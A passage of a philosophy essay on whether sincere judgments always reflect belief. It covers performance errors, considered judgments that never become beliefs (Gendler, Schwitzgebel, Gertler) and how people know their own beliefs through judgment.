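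Another argument for Zimmerman's principle comes from Moore's paradox. Barnett explains in *Cogito and Moore* that many philosophers think a judgment such as "It will rain, but I don't believe it will" defeats itself. They say that judging guarantees believing, so anyone who judges the whole sentence believes the first half, which makes the second half false. Barnett thinks a weaker connection is enough to explain the problem. If judging that it will rain is good evidence that a person believes it, then anyone who makes the combined judgment has good evidence that its second half is false.

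Barnett thinks judgments resemble silent assertions, which people usually make because they already hold the belief. On his view, someone trying to win a prize can silently affirm that Sydney is the capital of Australia without believing it. Zimmerman could fairly reply that this is not a judgment, since the person isn't trying to get the answer right. The traveller is a better example because their endorsement is sincere.

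Barnett also points out that people use "judgment" for quite different things, such as recalling that someone's name is Rene, reminding oneself not to interrupt, and reaching an answer to a maths problem without being confident in it. He doubts that one account fits them all. Similarly, *Self-knowledge and the capacity to judge* (2025) argues that judgment and belief stand in two different relations, because the capacity to judge has two functions. This seems the right lesson to draw from Jenkins's argument too. Someone who settles a question after weighing the evidence has very likely formed a belief. Saying "noon" over breakfast is more like recalling a name, and people often say the wrong name for someone they know well.

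### Judgments as beliefs that have become conscious

Another view ties judgment to belief more tightly than Zimmerman does, holding that a judgment is a standing belief that has become conscious. On this view, the traveller could not have judged that the flight leaves at noon without already believing it.

Silins replies that beliefs often cause judgments, and that a cause and its effect must be two different things. When someone asks Ana for her date of birth, her long-held belief about it seems to cause the thought she then has. But a defender of the identity view can say that the question caused Ana's belief to become conscious, just as an order can cause a submarine to surface without creating a second submarine. Silins's reply works only if the judgment is something more than the belief's becoming conscious, which his opponent denies.

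The flight case is a bigger problem for the identity view, which requires the traveller to have believed in a noon departure before speaking. Silins's description gives no sign of such a belief. The view is more plausible for a traveller who takes the noon flight every Monday and has just switched to a later one, because this person might still have the old belief alongside the new one. Silins accepts that people can believe each of two contradictory propositions, and Mandelbaum thinks that they hold many such pairs while endorsing at most one member of each. "Noon" would then express the old belief, which should also affect the traveller's other behaviour, such as what time they set an alarm for.

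Zimmerman discusses a very similar case in his 2018 book *Belief*, which Mandelbaum reviews critically. Someone who has just moved house is asked where they live and gives the old address. Zimmerman, who now ties belief to attention and self-control, says the person does not believe this answer. He says the answer comes from "relatively automatic linguistic habits", and that the person would give the new address if they paid more attention.

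This brings Zimmerman close to Silins about the flight, but he need not give up his earlier principle that all judgments come with beliefs. He could say that giving the old address out of habit is not genuine judging. The traveller's "noon" would then be neither judged nor believed, so it would not be an exception to the principle.

Mandelbaum objects that quick, inattentive answers do draw on beliefs. He uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. Mandelbaum cites Bago and De Neys (2019), who had people answer such problems quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, and then again without time pressure or the memory task. Only about 14% of the first answers were correct, yet about 90% of answers stayed the same when people had time to think. Mandelbaum adds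 that people had to use what they had just learned about the prices even to get the wrong answer.

These findings are evidence that at least some automatic answers involve belief. But they show that people use beliefs to reach their answers, which leaves open whether they believe every answer they give. The 90% figure also shows a difference from the flight example. Most people who said "10 cents" stood by it after a second look, which suggests that they believed it, whereas the traveller abandons "noon" after a moment's thought.

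Mandelbaum's further objection bears more directly on the traveller. Zimmerman's mover has the old address stored in memory, and Mandelbaum asks what such memories are if they are not beliefs. One answer is that people can remember information without still taking it to be true. Someone who remembers an old address, and remembers that it is old, doesn't believe that they live there.

### A state that only feels like judgment

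If Zimmerman's principle is correct and the traveller has no belief, then the traveller did not judge. Silins is prepared to accept this, because his argument still works if people can be in a state that feels just like judging while lacking the belief. On his view, this state would justify the traveller's second-order belief just as a judgment does.

Zimmerman objected to such a position in 2006, in a passage that Silins quotes. If the experience of judging can occur without belief, then some experiences of judging are not real judgments. Zimmerman argues that people who relied on experiences of judging to tell what they believe would not know their beliefs directly. They would have to infer them from inconclusive evidence or detect them by a kind of inner perception.

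Silins sees no reason to accept that these are the only options. He thinks an experience can justify a belief immediately, without support from any other belief, and still mislead. Visual experience seems to work like this. When a tomato looks red, a person is justified in thinking it is red without first establishing that their eyes are reliable, even though it could be white under a red light. Silins asks for an argument that experiences of judging can't also justify beliefs in this way, and Zimmerman's objection doesn't provide one.

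In any case, the objection is about how people know their beliefs. It does not show that a state that feels like judging must come with a belief, so performance errors are still possible. If the objection is right, Ana's assertion would still be a performance error, but she would have been wrong to think she was judging. She could not have discovered this from how it felt, because it felt the same as judging.

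### Two travellers and three theories of belief

How to classify a case also depends on what a belief is. Suppose two travellers, Lena and Omar, each say "noon" when someone asks what time their flight leaves, mean it, and take it back at once. Both flights leave at 1 p.m. Lena read this on her ticket last week and remembers it. Omar has never taken in a departure time for his flight.

In *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality*, Gertler discusses Declan Smithies's narrow definition of belief, on which to believe something is to be disposed to judge that it is so on considering the question. Lena considered the question and judged that her flight leaves at noon. But a disposition is a tendency, and a single answer does not establish one. On almost any other occasion she would judge that the flight leaves at 1 p.m., so that is what she believes, and something interfered with the disposition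 at breakfast. A defender of momentary belief could reply that her disposition changed for a few seconds. Smithies's definition allows this because it sets no minimum duration for a disposition.

Omar is a harder case for this definition. Suppose he associates flights with midday, so that "noon" would have come to him whenever anyone asked. Then long before breakfast he was disposed to judge that his flight leaves at noon, and by Smithies's definition he already believed it. Roche's account of implicit belief has the same result. On that account, a person implicitly believes something they have never endorsed if they would assent to it on considering it, without learning anything new. His example is the belief that Hillary Clinton has ten toes. That seems right for toes, but it seems wrong to credit Omar with a belief about his flight just because he would always make the same careless guess.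 If "noon" came to him only this once, and he could as easily have said half past ten, he has no such disposition and the problem does not arise.

Gertler contrasts Smithies's definition with Schwitzgebel's broader one, which also counts dispositions to act, reason and feel. Lena has ordered a taxi for half past ten and would not be alarmed to find herself still packing at ten, so she fits the pattern of dispositions for believing in a 1 p.m. departure and not a noon one. Omar fits neither pattern, since he would look at his ticket before arranging anything. During the few seconds in question, each might have repeated "noon" if asked again, or begun to work out when to leave, but these dispositions are a small part of the pattern for believing in a noon departure.

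Whether a small part is enough depends on how much weight one gives to endorsement. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) distinguishes an intellectualist approach, on which endorsing a claim is enough or nearly enough for believing it, from a pragmatic one, on which a believer must also live accordingly. On the intellectualist approach, both travellers come close to believing in a noon departure while they endorse it. Neither comes close on the pragmatic approach, which Schwitzgebel prefers because he thinks it directs attention to what matters most about belief. Someone waiting to drive Lena to the airport surely cares most about when she will be ready to leave.

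A third theory treats belief as information that is available to the mind. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, use it to explain the case of Kate, who has learned for a history test that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", feeling that she is only guessing. Rose and Schaffer think that she still believes Elizabeth died in 1603, in the sense of belief that knowledge requires, and that her panic has taken away only the occurrent belief.

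They give three reasons. Kate still has the date stored in memory. Her correct "guess" is presumably no accident, so she seems to be drawing on that memory. And her case resembles others in which something keeps a disposition from showing, as when a glass survives a blow because of its packaging but is still fragile.

Two of these reasons apply to Lena. She has the 1 p.m. departure stored in memory, and haste or habit could mask her disposition to recall it. The remaining reason does not apply, because Kate's memory led her to the right answer and Lena's did not. But Lena's correction is similar evidence, because she couldn't have come up with "1 p.m." a moment later, without looking at anything, unless the information had already been in her memory. So on this theory she believed that her flight left at 1 p.m. even while saying "noon".

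She may still have believed that the departure was at noon. Rose and Schaffer would say that she had an occurrent belief, since she consciously endorsed the claim. She might even have had a lasting belief if an old noon booking was still stored in her memory as current. Finding the right time in someone's memory is good evidence that they believe it, but they may also hold a conflicting belief.

Omar has nothing in memory about when his flight leaves. If belief is available information, he had no belief about the departure time, so his answer of "noon" neither reflected nor conflicted with one. His error is failing to notice that he doesn't know. It can still be a performance error, unless he was deliberately giving his best estimate.

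### Checking a particular case

The first test is what the speaker would have done a minute earlier. If Lena would have turned down an invitation to coffee at ten because she had a plane to catch, she already believed her plane left at noon, and her remark reported that belief. If she would have accepted, any belief that it left at noon began when she made the judgment. As with Ana, an earlier taxi booking is better evidence of what she already believed than her own word, though neither can rule out a belief that began only when she spoke.

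It also matters whether the speaker had contrary information available throughout. Roche argues that when people consider a question, their judgment tends to match what they already believed, unless they use new information or use stored information in a new way. Lena did neither at breakfast, yet her answer didn't match what she believed. A lapse would explain this exception.

The case is different if she looks up at a departure board, sees 12:00 next to her destination, and concludes that her flight leaves at noon. She starts to run, then notices that the row belongs to another airline. She responded sensibly to new information, and for a few seconds she believed that her flight left at noon. There is no reason to call this a performance error just because the belief was brief.

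The two cases also differ in how Lena corrected herself. She had to read the board again at the airport, but at breakfast she only had to remember. If a speaker gives up a claim only after getting new evidence, she probably believed it. A correction made without new evidence is a weaker sign of a performance error, because people can also give up a real belief just by thinking. Roche describes a man, Gareth, who believes that Hillary Clinton will be the next president, but who also holds several other beliefs that together imply it will be Joe Biden. Gareth could put these together and change a belief he had held for some time, without any new evidence.

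The amount of thinking a correction took can help distinguish a performance error from a belief held for a moment. Gareth has to draw a conclusion from several beliefs, while Lena only has to recall one fact that directly contradicts what she said. Omar needs his ticket to find out when the flight leaves, but he can take back "noon" as soon as he notices that he has no idea. Having to look up the time is therefore not evidence that he believed the flight left at noon.

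Speakers can also say whether "I forgot" or "I never thought that" fits better. If Lena says "I forgot they'd moved it to one", she implies that her flight used to leave at noon, which suggests that she had gone back to her old belief, perhaps for longer than the conversation. "I never thought that" fits better if she had the right time in mind all morning and can't explain her answer.

But people say "I forgot" both when they have lost a piece of information altogether and when it has slipped their mind for a moment, as the date slipped Kate's. If Rose and Schaffer are right, only people in the first case have stopped believing it. Asking the speaker what they thought the time was just before the conversation may help, but their answer is an interpretation of their own behavior, and the Lund experiment shows that such interpretations can be badly wrong.

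None of this evidence reveals much about the few seconds between the judgment and its correction. To distinguish a performance error from a momentary belief, we have to ask whether the judgment affected anything else during that time. Lena may have felt a jolt of alarm, stood up to get her coat, or told a friend that she couldn't stay. A belief in a noon departure would explain each of these. If several of them happened, it is hard to maintain that such a belief would explain nothing, and Silins's appeal to economy no longer supports him. If she said "noon" and nothing else happened, a performance error is the simpler explanation.

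It is simpler, but the evidence doesn't prove it. When someone immediately corrects a judgment that had no other effects, Silins and Zimmerman expect the same observations. They disagree about what the speaker would have done if something else had happened in those seconds, and usually nobody can find out. This matters little in practice, because whoever is driving Lena to the airport should plan for a 1 p.m. flight in either case.

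Interrupted judgments are also difficult to classify. Suppose Lena reads that her flight will leave from gate 14, judges that it will, and is distracted by a phone call. A minute later she has no idea which gate it is. She made no error, and she would not say "What was I thinking?" She may have gained a belief and lost it, or, as in Silins's example of a belief still being formed, she may never have finished forming one. Deciding between these would require a theory of how quickly beliefs form, which the dispositional theories do not include.

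Sometimes a person's old and new information both remain active for a long time. Imagine that Zimmerman's mover writes the new address on forms for weeks, but gives the old one on the phone and sometimes drives there after work. A lapse might explain one wrong answer, but neither a lapse nor a momentary belief explains the pattern well. The mover is more like Ben at the closed bridge. For such in-between beliefs, Schwitzgebel recommends describing the person's dispositions in more detail, which here means saying that the mover gets the address right on paper and wrong when tired.

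## Recognizing considered judgments that never become beliefs

Someone can think a claim through and defend it whenever the subject comes up, but not live by it. Haste or habit can explain why a traveller says "noon" or someone who has moved gives an old address, but neither explains this kind of claim. A hearer who has ruled out a lie, a wrong word and a lapse still can't assume that such a claim reflects a standing belief.

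### Six people who mean what they say

Peacocke describes an administrator who has excellent reasons for judging foreign degrees to be as good as domestic ones, and who says so for those reasons. But Peacocke thinks her hiring decisions and recommendations show that she does not really believe it. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, attributes this to prejudice, which keeps her judgment from producing the belief it normally would.

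Schwitzgebel adds three examples. One is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and often argues for it. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is capable. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

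Kaipeng, the trembling Stoic, can recite the arguments that death is not bad, and he accepts them as he recites them. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also regrets the death of a good person, and not only for the sake of those who will miss her.

Ben has read that his usual bridge is closed, but he still drives toward it two mornings in a row and leaves no extra time for the detour. He also persuades his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning, without noticing that his new route goes right past the cleaner's.

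Fear plays a larger part in the other two cases. Nishi Shah and David Velleman imagine an anxious flyer who concludes through reasoning that his plane will not crash, but goes on believing that it will. Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) describes visitors to a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon, who hesitate and feel dizzy when they step onto it even though they are sure it will hold them.

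Philosophers have given five main answers to the question of what such people believe.

### Belief as what a person endorses

Gendler thinks the visitor simply believes that the walkway is safe. The visitor says so without hesitation, would bet on it, and draws the right conclusions from it. Gendler explains the trembling with a different kind of state, an alief, which is a cluster of associations that a person's surroundings or thoughts can set off. An alief typically combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, which for the visitor are a long drop, fear and an urge to retreat.

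Gendler argues that more familiar explanations do not fit, because the visitor is not taking a gamble and has not forgotten that the glass is solid. Gendler once flew to Baltimore without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While explaining that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put it in. She can hardly have forgotten a fact that she was stating at that moment.

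Gendler also considers H. H. Price's idea of a half-belief, which a person drops when the stakes rise. Price's example is someone who avoids walking under ladders but goes under one without a qualm to catch a train. Gendler says she could cross a glass bridge to save her child but would still shudder. Since raising the stakes does not remove the reaction, she concludes that it is not a half-belief.

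Zimmerman also sided with the judgment in *The Nature of Belief* (2007), with the example of someone who absent-mindedly takes rubbish to where the bin used to be. It would be odd to call this person ignorant, or to argue with them about where the bin is now. As Schwitzgebel presents the argument, this oddness is evidence that the person doesn't believe the bin is in its old place.

Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions are more mixed. We can remind Ben of the email, and Ben can criticize himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. We can praise Juliet for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

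Gendler's main argument for separating belief from alief is that beliefs are supposed to change at once when the evidence changes, whereas aliefs change only as habits do. Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. When he starts parking in a new lot, he may immediately start walking toward it when he leaves his office, without further thought. But Juliet's considered view may be so tied to her politics that she would be slow to give it up if good evidence against it appeared.

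Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, makes a similar point with Sam, a teenager who says he doesn't need to work hard to get a good job. Sam would change his mind if his friends told him the job market had changed, but not if his family told him the same thing. What people say can be as unresponsive to evidence as what they do, so responsiveness to evidence is a poor reason for counting only what they say as belief.

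Schwitzgebel also has a practical objection. If believing is just a matter of judging correctly, people can settle into a "noxiously comfortable" view of themselves, in which having the right opinion about race is enough to be free of racist attitudes. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Gendler holds that something is wrong with anyone whose aliefs conflict with their beliefs. She can therefore criticize Juliet's reactions as harshly as Schwitzgebel does without calling them beliefs.

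The two agree about the walkway. Schwitzgebel accepts that a man trembling on a glass floor believes it will hold him, because the mismatch is narrow and arguably excusable. Juliet's mismatch is much broader and includes her conclusions about how able particular students and applicants are, which are harder to treat as a mere reflex like dizziness.

### Belief as what a person does

David Hunter takes the opposite view. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's goals if it were true. On this account, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, although she judges this to be false. Hunter calls a belief "alienated" when the believer judges it to be false or unjustified, and compares it to a smoker's unwanted craving for a cigarette.

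Peacocke reaches a similar verdict on the administrator, and Cassam defends it. Her judgment that the degrees are equal is some evidence that she believes it, but Cassam thinks her letters and hiring decisions outweigh that evidence, because they make sense only if she doesn't. He treats the anxious flyer differently, because the flyer may be afraid that the plane will crash, or unable to stop thinking about it, without believing that it will. Nothing similar seems to explain why the administrator keeps turning down foreign graduates.

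Schwitzgebel finds this approach tempting. If he had to choose one belief for Juliet, he would choose the racist one, because it better captures how she treats people from day to day. But he objects that no one says, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but I judge that belief to be false."

People do say similar things about other subjects, though. Cassam repeats M. G. F. Martin's example of a father who realizes he is convinced that his son is a great painter, but distances himself from this conviction because he lacks evidence for it. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, says such remarks are fairly common in therapy.

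Schwitzgebel's stronger objection is that someone who rejects a claim lacks some of the dispositions that normally come with believing it, such as defending it in an argument or relying on it when thinking carefully. He concludes that an alienated belief is always a partial one.

Phobias are also a problem for the view that belief follows behavior. In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2013) compares two visitors to the glass walkway, one who is calm and one, Fiona, who is terrified of heights. Both judge that the walkway is safe, would bet on its safety, and draw the same conclusions from that judgment. The obvious explanation of why the calm visitor does this is that they believe the walkway is safe. Albahari thinks it would be inconsistent to reject that explanation for Fiona just because she is panicking.

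### Shifting and contradictory beliefs

Perhaps these people believe different things at different times. Rowbottom suggests that Kaipeng's confidence drops on the battlefield because being wrong about death would now be much worse for him, so arguments that seemed good enough in the barracks no longer do.

Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. There should be an answer, because people keep their beliefs when they turn to other things. Rowbottom replies that there is one, because her confidence may change only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black student.

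Rowbottom has more difficulty explaining conflicts that occur at a single moment. For example, Juliet might undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom answers that her confidence in equality may be lower than she thinks, or may fluctuate too fast for her to notice. He admits that it would be very difficult to tell rapid shifts from an unusual but stable set of dispositions. His explanation is therefore hard to refute or support. He claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in some of these cases.

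Ben is a better candidate. Even Schwitzgebel allows that Ben may fully believe the bridge is closed while reading the email and then slip into a more mixed state.

Gertler argues that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Her example is Nick, whose family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one immediately throws a pinch over one's shoulder. He now regards this as superstition and can explain why, but he still feels a sense of doom when he spills salt and throws the pinch. When he feels self-destructive, he spills salt on purpose and skips the ritual.

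Gertler gives two sets of conditions and thinks either is enough for a lasting belief. A person meets the first if they have endorsed the claim, stored it in memory and can readily recall it. They meet the second if the claim guides what they do and feel, given what they want. Nick may meet the first set for "Spilling salt is harmless" and the second for "Spilling salt brings bad luck".

Schwitzgebel objects that it is confusing to say that Juliet believes in racial equality and also believes the opposite. To clarify the claim, one has to explain that she reacts like an egalitarian in some respects and not in others. He sees nothing to gain from also saying that she holds both beliefs.

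He also thinks that flatly contradictory beliefs are impossible, since nobody can fit both patterns of dispositions well at the same time. He acknowledges that he may be assuming what he is trying to prove. Gertler requires much less for belief than he does, so Nick can meet both of her conditions without fully fitting either pattern. They disagree mainly about how much it takes to believe something, and Nick's case cannot settle that.

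### Is "in between" an answer?

Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben have in-between beliefs. He compares them to a man who is five foot eleven. It isn't quite right to say that the man is tall or that he isn't, so a careful speaker would give his height. Similarly, Schwitzgebel's computer is stable unless he has recently printed something. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print a dissertation.

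On his view, there is no sharp line where belief begins, since people can have more or fewer of the dispositions involved. He thinks the main rival theories also have to allow for borderline cases. For example, if a belief is a representation that plays a certain role in the mind, a representation may play only part of that role.

Answering "sort of" can seem to avoid the question of whether Juliet believes in racial equality. Albahari makes a version of this objection, arguing that Schwitzgebel cannot say that Fiona bets on the walkway because she believes it is safe, only that she is disposed to judge that it is.

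Schwitzgebel could reply that Fiona, like the man trembling on the glass floor, does believe it, since her phobia affects only a narrow range of her reactions. He says a plain answer about Juliet will do when the purpose is clear. We can say she believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, and that she doesn't if one black student is warning another about her class. When someone wants to know about her in general, he recommends describing what she does and when. That description answers the question, but a student who hears only that Juliet is "in between" learns very little.

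Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-between believing» and degrees of belief*, argues that degrees of belief could explain the same cases as in-between believing with fewer problems. Schwitzgebel thinks a single number often leaves out too much, because people can depart from the usual pattern in many different ways. If Juliet, for example, were only 60% confident that the races are equally intelligent, we would expect her to hedge when she argues for it, but she doesn't.

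Ben seems to know that the bridge is closed, and most philosophers think that people believe whatever they know, so it is difficult to deny that he believes it. Schwitzgebel accepts that Ben knows it but denies that knowing requires fully believing. He thinks that knowledge involves a capacity, such as being able to recall a fact, while belief involves a tendency to act and think accordingly. Ben can recall the closure but does not reliably act and think as if the bridge were closed.

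Jenson (2015) argues, more radically, that if what people say they believe differs greatly from what their behavior suggests they believe, this is evidence that there may be no such thing as belief.

Albahari makes the more modest claim that the cases may need different diagnoses. She asks how people would typically act and feel if they believed the opposite of what they say. Visitors who believed the walkway was dangerous would try to get off it. The hesitant visitors instead grin and feel proud, so she thinks they have only an alief that it is dangerous. Fiona behaves as if she were in danger, and Juliet behaves much as a racist would, so Albahari thinks each has two contradictory beliefs.

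She treats lapses of attention differently. A man who flips a light switch although he knows the bulb has burned out will stop as soon as he notices, and would happily replace it. She thinks he believes the bulb is broken and has at most an in-between belief that it works.

Rowbottom also allows that different cases may need different explanations. This seems right, since the hesitant visitor and Juliet have little in common beyond saying one thing and showing signs of another. Albahari's question is useful even to those who reject her diagnoses, because it gives them particular actions and feelings to look for.

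### Why asking again does not help

None of these claims is a performance error, because none results from a lapse. Juliet's claim may not reflect what she believes, and Hunter would say that it doesn't, but she reached it by studying the research. Silins's traveller disowns "noon" after a moment's thought, but Juliet, if shown how she had graded her students, would presumably still say that the races are equally intelligent and be ashamed of the grades.

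Ben's lapse causes an error in his driving. He is like Norman's driver, who went home without the fish. When Ben reaches the bridge and smacks his forehead, he is wondering why he drove there, not taking back his judgment that it is closed.

But disowning a remark doesn't prove that it was a performance error. Schwitzgebel suggests that Juliet may have fleeting racist thoughts that she quickly rejects. Suppose she reads an excellent essay by a black student, says "He can't have written this himself", and takes it back at once. This looks just like the traveller's "noon". But if she has had similar thoughts about black students for years, the remark fits her everyday reactions better than her considered view does. Her retraction shows what she endorses, but we need other evidence to tell whether the remark was out of character.

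Asking the same question again can expose a lapse, because the traveller is likely to say "three" the second time. But Juliet will give the same answer and the same reasons each time she is asked. Her consistency is good evidence that she means what she says, but not that she grades fairly. It only confirms what was already clear, that she is disposed to judge in favor of equality.

The same problem arises when people question themselves. If Nick uses the transparency method, he considers whether spilling salt brings bad luck, reviews the evidence, and answers no. He can do this every day without discovering why he keeps throwing salt over his shoulder. Gertler suggests he instead imagine the salt falling and notice how he feels. If the thought fills him with foreboding, he may conclude that he still believes the superstition.

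To find considered judgments that never became beliefs, one has to compare what people say with what they decide, what surprises them, and what they infer when nobody has raised the subject.

### Checking the administrator's claim

Suppose Peacocke's administrator has screened job applications for three years, and a colleague wants to know whether she believes that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones. The colleague could look at several kinds of evidence:

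- Her answers. If she says in March and again in June that the degrees are equal, and gives good reasons both times, a lapse is very unlikely. Her answers don't show how she treats applicants.
- Her shortlists. Suppose she has shortlisted half of the applicants with domestic degrees, but only a tenth of equally qualified applicants with foreign ones. This is strong evidence that she does not act on her judgment, unless something else explains it, such as a licensing rule or a manager who insists on local graduates. A single rejection would show very little.
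- Her surprise. If an assistant with a foreign degree turns out to be excellent and this astonishes her, she probably expected less. But she might be just as surprised by any excellent assistant, so the colleague should compare her reaction to an equally good one with a domestic degree.
- Her inferences. If the degrees are equal, foreign graduates do not need an extra test to prove it. If she sets them one and sees no conflict until someone points it out, her judgment is not guiding her reasoning about particular people. If she notices the conflict herself and drops the test, it is guiding at least some of it.
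- Her response to the figures. She might decide that foreign degrees are worse after all, which would be a change of mind. She might say that she never thought they were equal, in which case the colleague should ask whether her earlier answers were sincere. Or she might repeat that they are equal and promise to do better, and then the next round of applications will show whether anything has changed.

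The colleague should be careful about accepting excuses for her own decisions. Schwitzgebel agrees that people sometimes have a belief and fail to act on it for an unrelated reason. For example, someone who thinks the ice is thin may not warn the other skaters because he would enjoy watching them fall in. But if the colleague finds a new excuse for every rejected applicant, saying that she believes the degrees are equal no longer helps predict what she will do.

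If her shortlists, surprise and inferences all count against her claim, it is hard to reject Peacocke's verdict that she doesn't believe it, although Gendler could still say that she believes it and has a conflicting alief. If she drops the extra test and recommends foreign graduates for promotion, but rarely shortlists new ones, "in between" describes her better. A foreign graduate deciding whether to apply should look at her shortlists in either case. Someone who needs a speaker to defend the value of foreign degrees can rely on what she says.

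## Working out how much one assertion shows about belief

A colleague can learn a lot about what an administrator believes from three years of the administrator's shortlists. Usually there is only a single assertion to interpret, and the speaker and the hearer each have to decide what it shows about the speaker's beliefs. The speaker made the judgment, while the hearer has only the words and some background knowledge about the speaker.

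### Looking outward to find out what one believes

Gareth Evans wrote in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that a speaker who is asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war attends to the same outward phenomena as if he had been asked whether there will be one. He thinks about the state of the world, and from his answer he also learns what he believes. Evans claimed that this procedure, known as the transparency method, necessarily gives people knowledge of their own minds, and that even a determined sceptic could find no gap "in which to insert his knife".

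Silins finds several ways in which a person's answer to a question can fail to show what they believe. Asked whether it will rain a month from now, a person may answer "maybe", but the right answer to whether they believe it will rain is "no". Someone with two contradictory beliefs may answer from one of them and wrongly conclude that they lack the other. Thinking about a question can also change what one believes about it, so weighing the arguments for God's existence is a poor way to find out whether one already believed in God.

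Gertler develops this last problem with an analogy. Suppose you find out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. You will get a true answer, but you won't learn what your toes were doing when you asked. Similarly, someone who looks out of the window when asked "Do you believe that it is raining?" may only then form the belief. If Ana checks her ticket before telling her brother "noon", her answer shows what she believes now but may show nothing about what she believed before he asked.

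In 2005, Alex Byrne turned Evans's method into a rule: "If p, believe that you believe that p", where p stands for any claim. Someone follows the rule when they recognize that something is so and, because of that, come to believe that they believe it. This looks like bad reasoning, since rain tomorrow doesn't make it likely that any particular person believes it will rain.

Byrne defends the rule in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). He argues that anyone who reasons from a premise believes that premise, so the conclusion "I believe it" is true even if the premise is false or groundless. If you conclude that you will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told you so, you are still right that you believe it. The rule works only in one's own case, which would explain why people can't learn about other people's beliefs in the same way. In reply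 to Gertler, Byrne says he never proposed that people can discover what they believed earlier by examining the evidence now.

Roche points out that this defence assumes that concluding something is enough to make one believe it. If concluding is judging, the flight case is a problem. The traveller judges that the flight leaves at noon, follows the rule, and arrives at "I believe it leaves at noon", which is false. Byrne could agree with Zimmerman that anyone who judges something believes it, at least for that moment. Otherwise, his rule is reliable only to the extent that people believe what they judge.

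Silins also doubts that people infer what they believe from premises about the world. A conclusion drawn from an unjustified premise is normally unjustified too, but a person can know that they hold an unjustified belief. *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* adds that the supposed inference fails in the past tense, for other people, and in hypothetical reasoning. Supposing that it will rain gives nobody a reason to suppose that they believe it will. The paper proposes instead that one mental act can be both a judgment that something is so and an attribution to oneself of the belief that it is. This removes the puzzling step from the world to the mind, but a traveller who thinks "I believe it leaves at noon" without having that standing belief would still be wrong.

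### Judgment as evidence about one's own beliefs

Silins's own account relies on the act of judging rather than on what is judged. If you judge that it is 9:02 in the morning, your judgment is good evidence that you believe it, whereas the fact that it is 9:02 is hardly evidence that anyone believes it. He holds that judging something gives a person immediate but fallible justification for the second-order belief that they believe it.

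"Immediate" again means without support from any other belief. Silins can work out that you believe your pants are on fire from the fact that they are, but only because he knows that people tend to notice this. You don't need any such background information about yourself. Cassam disagrees, arguing that the transparency method involves conscious reasoning and so the knowledge gained by it isn't immediate. That seems right for someone who thinks through the prospects of a world war before answering, but it is less convincing for the traveller, who blurts out an answer without reasoning.

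"Fallible" means that a person can make the judgment, and so have the justification, even when the second-order belief is false. Silins needs performance errors for this, because if everyone who judged something also believed it, judgments would be an infallible guide to one's beliefs at that moment. A belief that is still forming is only a minor exception, because "I believe it" becomes true almost at once, whereas the traveller's "I believe it leaves at noon" never does. Peacocke's administrator may be another exception, but only if one accepts that she doesn't believe what she so often says.

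Silins supports his thesis by using it to explain Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore's example was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". The sentence could be true, since people forget where they have been, yet it is absurd to say it. Silins explains why it would be irrational even to think it:

1. Anyone who judges the whole sentence judges both halves.
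2. Judging the first half, "I went to the pictures", gives them justification for thinking that they believe they went.
3. The second half denies that they believe this.

So the person is ignoring evidence that their own judgment provides. Silins allows rare exceptions in which other evidence outweighs the judgment. The anxious flyer, for instance, might reasonably judge, "My plane will land safely, but I don't believe that it will."

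A speaker who corrects a performance error can sound as if they were making a Moorean assertion, as in "My flight leaves at noon. No, I don't believe that." This isn't absurd, because the speaker no longer judges that the flight leaves at noon by the time they deny believing it.

### Must the justification come from the belief itself?

Constitutivists such as Zimmerman can object that Silins has misidentified the source of justification. On their view, your belief that Paris is in France justifies you in thinking that you have that belief. Silins can accept that beliefs provide such justification, as long as judgments do too. His thesis is threatened only if only the belief can provide it. In that case, the traveller, who does not believe that the departure is at noon, would have no introspective justification for thinking that they believe it, however much it seemed to them that they did.

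Silins replies with the example of a runner who regularly races against his Nemesis. The runner has learned by introspection that when he believes Nemesis is in a race, he almost always believes he will lose. Today he notes that he believes Nemesis is racing and infers that he believes he will lose. But this time he doesn't believe he will lose, so his conclusion is false, even though he has good reason for it. That reason is introspective in Silins's sense because it starts from the runner's access to his own mind, a kind of access that nobody else has to it.

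A constitutivist can answer that the runner's justification is inferential, and that only a belief can give a person immediate justification for thinking they have it. The best argument Silins knows for this narrower claim has two premises. One is that people who lack a belief always have immediate justification for thinking they lack it. The other is that nobody can have justification for each of two contradictory claims. It follows that people who lack a belief have no immediate justification for thinking they have it.

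Silins thinks this argument uses "justification" in two senses. The first premise is plausible only if the justification can be outweighed, since a therapist might persuade people that they have a belief they seem to lack. But the second premise is false in that sense, because people often have some evidence on both sides of a question.

This reply defeats the argument but doesn't prove that judgments justify second-order beliefs. Silins admits that his examples won't convince a constitutivist, who will deny that they involve any immediate justification. But the burden of proof seems to be on the constitutivist, because Silins's thesis explains why the traveller's mistake about their own mind is so reasonable.

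### What a sincere assertion feels like

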